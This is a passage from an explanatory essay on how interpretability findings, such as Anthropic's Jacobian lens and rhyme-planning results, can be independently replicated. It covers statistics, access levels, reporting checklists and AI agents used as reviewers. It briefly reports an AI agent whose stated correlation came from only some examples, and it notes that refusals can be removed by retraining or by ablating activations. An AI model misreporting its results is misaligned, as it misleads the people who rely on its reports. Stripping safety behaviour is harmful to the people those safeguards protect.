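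Holm's procedure, a simple correction, sorts the 30 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 30, the next with 0.05 ÷ 29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the layers reported. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction to every comparison a researcher ran, not only those the researcher wants to report.

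The illustrated design mostly avoids the problem by using other concepts to choose its layers. If the researchers search for the best layer on the test prompts, they should run the same search for the sham swap, then compare the real swap at its best layer with the sham at its own best layer.

A well-controlled experiment would test several layers, because results can differ between them. In Gemma 3 27B, Karne counted how often a feature labelled with a topic failed to respond to a sentence on that topic. At layer 16, it failed 1.02 times as often in Serbian Cyrillic as in Serbian Latin, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.12. At layer 53, it failed 1.35 times as often. A study of layer 16 alone would have found the scripts nearly equal. The ratio rose from each layer to the next across the four Karne tested, so the result at layer 53 is less likely to be due to chance.

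Checking the results while the experiment runs causes a similar problem. If researchers stop as soon as the swap looks convincing, ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever researchers stop a swapping or patching experiment. Researchers who don't use these intervals should fix the number of trials in advance.

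### Writing the plan down first

Most of these safeguards depend on when someone made a decision, which readers can't tell from the finished paper. Preregistration solves this by recording the plan before the test. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, preregistered its plan for each model in a short document in git, a system that records changes to files. The document fixed the data split, the layers, the method for computing the direction, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. The researchers computed results on the held-out data only after that, and they reported all the predictions, including those that failed.

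For the spider experiment, the plan might require the real swap to beat the sham by at least 30 points in each language, with a concept-level interval that excludes zero. It should also cover small decisions. When two of Karne's speakers corrected the same sentence differently, Karne chose between the corrections by whether the sentence's number in the source dataset was odd or even, a rule Karne had set before looking at any corrections.

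### What each result would mean

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The real swap works in every version, the controls give "eight" only rarely, and the answer swap takes effect later | The English direction carries the concept in these languages, for questions like these |
| As above, but the interval for a gap between languages extends beyond the margin | The concept transfers, but whether it transfers equally well is unresolved |
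| The swap works only in English | The direction is specific to English; a direction found in French might still transfer |
| It works in French and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic or Chinese | The direction depends on Latin script, or the model handles the other scripts less well |
| It works in both Serbian scripts but not in Chinese | Script alone isn't the obstacle |
| The model answers a French question with the English "eight" | The direction carries the concept but also pushes towards English |
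| The sham works as well as the real swap | The effect is a general disturbance |
| Swapping in "teapot" also gives "eight" | "Eight" is the model's fallback answer |
| The real swap and the answer swap take effect at the same layers | The "spider" direction may simply contain "eight" |
| The false friend works as well | The direction follows spelling |
| The swap fails in English too | The method failed, so the experiment says nothing about other languages |

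### What should a second lab keep, and what should it change?

A second lab should begin with the same model, prompts, accepted answers, direction recipe, success rule and margins, but write its own code. Next it should change the concepts, because having only six is the weakest part of the design. People who haven't seen which of the original six worked should choose the new ones. After that, the lab can keep the prompts and change the tool, such as by using Jacobian lens directions instead of averaged activations. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

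The lab should change the model last, and then rerun the procedure for choosing layers and strength rather than reuse the earlier values. In Jacopin's rhyme tests, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across combinations of model and transcoder, so copying one lab's setting could make a working method appear to fail. The new model will also answer a different set of questions correctly. The lab should compare the two models on the questions both can answer, and report separately how many questions each model failed.

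If the second lab finds a weaker effect, it needs a rule for when to doubt the original result. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation study, uses the "small telescopes" rule, which sets the threshold at the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If the new data rule out an effect that large, the original experiment was too small to reliably detect whatever effect there is. The effect may still exist, but the first lab's result is no longer good evidence for it.

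## What access and reporting does independent replication need?

A second lab can follow such a plan only if it can access the model's activations and knows exactly what the first lab did. Outsiders can't access Claude's activations, and those who tried to repeat the rhyme experiment also lacked some of its settings.

### Levels of access

| Access | What an outsider can do | Example of a claim this can test |
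|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send text and read the answer | The model answers the spider question correctly |
| Tests run by the developer | Propose an experiment and receive the results | Removing "France" makes it harder for the model to avoid naming France |
| Remote experiments | Read and change activations on someone else's computers | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer |
| Open weights | Do all this on a private copy, and retrain it | Training a model not to refuse makes it better at introspection |
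| Open weights, training data and checkpoints | Follow a representation through training | Shared concepts appear early |

Outputs are enough to show that a model can do a task, but not how it does it, because very different computations could produce the same answer. Outsiders can learn more if the developer runs tests for them, because they can influence which experiments happen, but they still have to trust the developer to run and report those experiments correctly.

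Remote experiments remove most of that dependence. NNsight is a Python package for reading and changing a model's activations, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs NNsight experiments on large models. The researcher writes code that specifies a layer and what to save or replace there. NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, a list of operations to carry out while the model runs. NDIF keeps the model loaded across several graphics processors (GPUs), executes the graph, and sends back the results. Many researchers share the same loaded copy, which makes each experiment much cheaper.

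Researchers can register for a free key to use several Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, according to NDIF's *NNsight* page. They can also request other open models, including checkpoints from partway through training, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. A shared service like this is meant to reduce the kind of cost faced by the researcher who used a compressed version of the largest Llama for the introspection test.

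With open weights, a lab can keep a fixed copy that nobody else can update or withdraw, but it still has to record which copy it used. *jspace lenses*, an outsider's collection of Jacobian lenses (J-lenses) for five open models, lists the exact revision of each model and the number of prompts used to fit each lens. Open weights can still come with conditions. Users must accept Google's terms before downloading Gemma, and the same terms cover lens files made from Gemma's weights.

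Some tests require checkpoints or training data as well as the finished weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open how early in training the structure it describes appears, and whether it appears gradually or abruptly. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for successive stages of a model whose developer published its checkpoints, so anyone can study these questions in that model. A lab with access to the training data can also check whether it included a test question or a poem.

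### What nobody outside can check

No outsider can currently check the J-lens readings from Claude, the success rates of the swaps, the 20% detection rate in the introspection test, or the rhyme features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin points out that the model and transcoder used in the rhyme experiment are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked that experiment from end to end.

Developers usually defend withholding weights for safety and commercial reasons. Anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Weights are also expensive to produce, and competitors could use them. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), the paper that introduced both tools, supports openness but cautions that transparency could help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities.

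These are good reasons not to publish the weights, but they count less against remote experiments. NDIF describes NNsight as a form of "structured access", in which researchers probe and modify a model without receiving its weights. The models it lists are open, but a company could offer similar access to a closed model.

Some risk would remain, because a researcher who can edit activations can remove the directions associated with refusal, and someone who collects enough activations might learn to imitate the model. But many replications need little access. To check the spider result, for example, an outsider could submit 50 questions, a layer range and pairs of words to swap, and get back only the probabilities of the candidate answers. The developer could review the questions first and limit the number of runs.

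### The invited review of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic didn't offer outsiders that kind of access for the J-lens, but it did more than most developers. It sent drafts to outside researchers and published some of their commentaries with the paper. It also released code and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration that uses open models, as described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

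Seven well-qualified people wrote the published commentaries on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped to develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues study possible consciousness in AI, and the seventh commentator was Nanda. The paper thanks 23 people outside the project for comments on earlier versions.

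The exchange changed the paper, which Anthropic was still revising. Dehaene and colleagues describe several rounds of discussion in late May and early June 2026, about a month before publication. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting tests that psychologists use on people. One test, in which a person must avoid an automatic response, inspired the experiment with the croissants and the Louvre. Another led to a trial in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. In preliminary results, removing the most active lens directions hurt Claude's predictions when other words separated the first and last words, but not when the two were adjacent.

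Early access also meant that readers got the first outside test along with the original claims. Nanda's team had a draft, so they could try the method on Qwen before publication, and Anthropic published the failures as well as the successes.

Anthropic's released code made it easier to check tests that Anthropic had not invited. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* used a separately written version and compared it with Anthropic's. This is a good compromise, because researchers who only run the original code will repeat any mistakes in it, and those who ignore it may test a slightly different method without noticing.

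*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* lists several details that the formula for the lens doesn't settle. Anthropic's code records the residual stream as it leaves each layer. Recording it as it enters gives the neighbouring layer's lens, which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the right one, and a replicator could easily mistake the difference for noise. The calculation also stops at the second-to-last layer, although the formula refers to the final one.

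The order of averaging also matters. The lens averages over the positions in each prompt, then across prompts. If one prompt had 900 usable positions and another had 100, each would count for half, whereas pooling all the positions would give the longer prompt 90% of the weight.

The arrangement's main weakness is that Anthropic chose the reviewers. Dehaene and Naccache had an interest in the outcome, since the paper supports the usefulness of their theory. They called the finding a landmark, but also said that one of the theory's central predictions still needed a full demonstration. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda says he already suspected models had such a space, so he didn't need much evidence to be convinced. Erik Hoel, who was not one of the reviewers, published the sharpest objection to the paper's three blocks of layers.

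The review also had no independent editor who could require another experiment or delay publication. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Nanda's failed tests, but they were part of a very favourable review, so this one case doesn't show what a developer would do with a hostile review.

The second weakness is that, judging by their commentaries, the commentators never had direct access to Claude's activations. Anthropic's staff ran the new experiments on Claude, and Nanda's team ran its own on Qwen. The arrangement therefore combined expert criticism of the original study with a generalisation test, but didn't include a strict replication.

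According to the README for *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's repository, nobody maintains the code and it doesn't accept contributions. The licence lets others correct and republish it, but users then have to find out which version is right. Many will skip the code and download ready-made lenses from Neuronpedia, which fitted them with Anthropic's library. If that library has an error, every study that uses these lenses will share it, and agreement between the studies will look like confirmation.

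### What a replication costs

The main computing cost of a J-lens is backward passes, in which the computer works back through the network to find how each activation affects the output. Each prompt needs about one pass for every dimension of the residual stream:

number of passes ≈ number of prompts × number of dimensions

For a model with 5,000 dimensions, Anthropic's default of 1,000 prompts would take about 5 million passes, while the 25 prompts that Nanda's team used for Qwen 3.6 27B would take 125,000. The README recommends about 100 prompts for usable results, but Nanda judges from Anthropic's comparisons that 10 are almost as good as 1,000.

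For the Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, four prompts took about an hour on eight H200s, which are high-end Nvidia GPUs. If the time grows in proportion to the number of prompts, and each GPU costs an assumed $4 an hour to rent, the costs would be:

| Prompts | Time on eight H200s | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 hour | 8 | $32 |
| 25 | About 6 hours | 50 | $200 |
| 1,000 | About 10 days | 2,000 | $8,000 |

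These rough figures cover only fitting the lens, but they suggest that computing costs needn't stop a university group from testing a J-lens on a very large open model. Technical problems are a more likely obstacle. Nanda expects that for models too large for one machine, most of the difficulty will be getting a backward pass to work at all.

Smaller tests can run on consumer hardware. *JLence* used a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory and a few hundred lines of code. Jacopin ran all the rhyme experiments on one consumer graphics card, where searching a transcoder for rhyme features took three or four minutes. But Jacopin relied on transcoders that others had already trained. Training one as large as Anthropic's would be a much larger project, so the original choice of tool partly determines who has the resources to repeat a study.

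Labour is often the larger expense. Nanda reports that a coding agent reproduced the J-lens fairly well from the paper, but people still had to write questions of the right difficulty for Qwen and check the agent's work. A replicator may also spend days finding out that a surprising result comes from a software setting.

### What a paper should report

Jacopin complained that Anthropic's paper gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities for the rhyme experiment, and that its figures were interactive charts without the underlying numbers. Anyone repeating the work had to guess the settings and couldn't compare the results precisely.

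Those complaints, together with errors that Jacopin and others found in their own work, suggest a minimum list:

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model revision, numerical precision and software versions | A software change moved one of Jacopin's results from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights |
| The exact tokens scored | Jacopin's code scored "self" when it should have scored "myself" |
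| The layer, the point within it and the token positions | A lens for the wrong layer can look almost right |
| How the researchers searched for features, and how many they tried | Correcting a ranking rule raised one effect on Llama from almost zero to about 0.9 |
| The strength of each intervention, and the range tried | A strength that works on one model may do nothing on another |
| Probabilities before and after, and the effect on the text | A huge relative increase can leave a word very unlikely |
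| The rule for counting a success | Text that merely repeats the injected word may count |
| Prompts, raw outputs and the numbers behind every figure | Nobody can rescore the results |
| Controls, and the smallest effect the test could detect | A small test can look like strong evidence of no effect |

The J-lens release does well on some of these points. It includes the prompts for the main experiments and the comparisons between lenses, but not the text used to fit the lenses.

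Jacopin's own repository shows how to make the remaining checks easy to run. One part contains the saved results behind every number in the paper. A second recalculates the tables and statistics from those results in minutes, without a GPU, and a third reruns the experiments from the beginning. A developer with a closed model could publish the first two parts, which would let outsiders find mistakes in the scoring and statistics, though not in the code that produced the activations.

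### Checklists and reproducibility tracks

The NeurIPS machine-learning conference already requires authors to complete a checklist on whether they have given enough detail to reproduce the main results, shared code and data, and reported their settings, error bars and computing resources. These questions overlap with the list above but are much more general. A researcher could truthfully answer that a paper describes its experimental settings without realising that it omits the steering strength. Questions written for interpretability would make such gaps easier to spot.

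Under the NeurIPS guidance, which makes allowances for closed models, other researchers should still have some way to verify the results. Researchers outside Anthropic currently have no way to verify a claim about Claude's activations.

Some venues invite replications. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, had a special track in 2026 on the reproducibility and reliability of interpretability analyses. Jacopin organised the rhyme study around the track's themes (generalisability, ablation, baselines and evaluation) and submitted an early version there.

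The reviews improved the study considerably. In the early version, the test in which models wrote a whole line used one prompt and 20 lines per condition. A reviewer asked how small an effect it could detect, and it turned out that the test couldn't reliably distinguish a success rate near zero from one just under 40%. Only the rerun, with 8,640 lines, showed that the injected word was opening the line. The first version also reported a drop in Llama's normal rhyming that did not hold up. Jacopin withdrew the conclusion that the models improvise, and now says only that the tests didn't find a plan.

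Jacopin hadn't chosen these reviewers, who were anonymous. They could demand better evidence, but the study remained limited to small open models because they had no way to provide better access.

### Can AI agents do the checking?

Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that can do this for them. The agents check whether a study's claims match its evidence, run the code, attempt a replication and test whether the findings extend to new data or models. The agent that attempts the replication has no access to the original report, so it can't copy its results. Another agent then compares the two sets of results.

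In one study, researchers evaluated 30 interpretability projects. People wrote 10 of them, and AI agents produced the other 20, half by repeating published work and half by exploring open questions. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and on average 60% of the checks on running the code failed. Common causes were missing packages, trouble loading models, and arrays of the wrong shape.

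These figures don't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong, because one failed check was enough to count against a project, and the system marked a check as passed only if it passed in all three runs. In the AI agents' projects, the code often hit an early error that was later corrected. The study also included only 10 human projects, too few to show much about how often published interpretability research fails.

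In a more serious failure, an AI agent studying how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its proposed circuit. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs. The original agent had calculated the correlation on only some of the examples. Although the new figure was better for the circuit, the discrepancy mattered because the reported method didn't produce the reported number. A reviewer who read only the paper would have had no reason to suspect this.

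People checking the same projects took an average of 2.2 hours each and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 they had missed. Its agreement with the human judgements fell from over 80% to about 45% when it couldn't see or run the code. This is good evidence that running code helps, but the human judges were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them assessed each project. Bai and colleagues also noticed that the system could find more problems without a checklist, so required checks may narrow what a reviewer looks for.

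Agents have another weakness when they replicate well-known findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six published analyses, including the John-and-Mary circuit. The agent had to design experiments and work out what each component did. Its explanations often matched those of the human researchers, which at first looked like successful replication.

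But Claude showed signs of having memorised the published answer to at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system, in which Claude explained a fixed set of results without designing any experiments, did about as well as the agent. So a correct answer doesn't show that an agent's experiments led it there. Hiding the original report, as MechEvalAgent does, doesn't help if the underlying model learned the result in training.

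The published answers weren't always reliable either. An earlier study had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent would have been scored as correct for giving the published description, even though a different answer might have been more accurate.

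Haklay and colleagues propose scoring explanations by whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace each other, which requires no published answer for comparison. Replications could also give agents altered copies of a study, some with a planted error or a changed result. An agent that still reports the original result is relying on memory. For now, agents are most useful for finding broken code and mismatched numbers, which a person can then confirm.

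### Who does the work, and who pays?

Public money and philanthropy pay for some of the equipment. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes a partnership between Northeastern University and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The US National Science Foundation funds the project, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has supported several of the people working on it. This funding lowers the cost of running an experiment, but it doesn't pay researchers to spend months repeating another lab's work.

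A plain replication, with no new tool or discovery, usually earns less credit than original research and can take just as long, so people tend to repeat work for other reasons. Nanda wants to use the J-lens to audit Gemini, Google's own model, and did the Qwen work with two researchers from MATS, a mentoring programme in AI safety. Their review also included a new finding, that Chinese tokens appear when Qwen reads ambiguous sentences.

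A method's usefulness and the resources it requires affect which findings people test. Several replications of the J-lens, a useful method that needs few resources, appeared within months, while a finding that has no immediate use and depends on a resource-intensive transcoder may get none. Wanting to use a method may also affect the results, because it gives people a reason to keep adjusting the method until it works. Those who fail may suspect they made a mistake and never publish. Nanda's team reported its failures, but many people in that position would have left them out.

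Developers could pay for replications of their own work, and they have the most to gain from being believed. This conflict of interest would be less of a problem if someone else, such as a conference or a public funder, chose the replicators, and the contract let the replicators publish whatever they found. The developer would supply remote access to the original model. For a test as small as the J-lens swaps, arranging that access would probably cost more than the computing.
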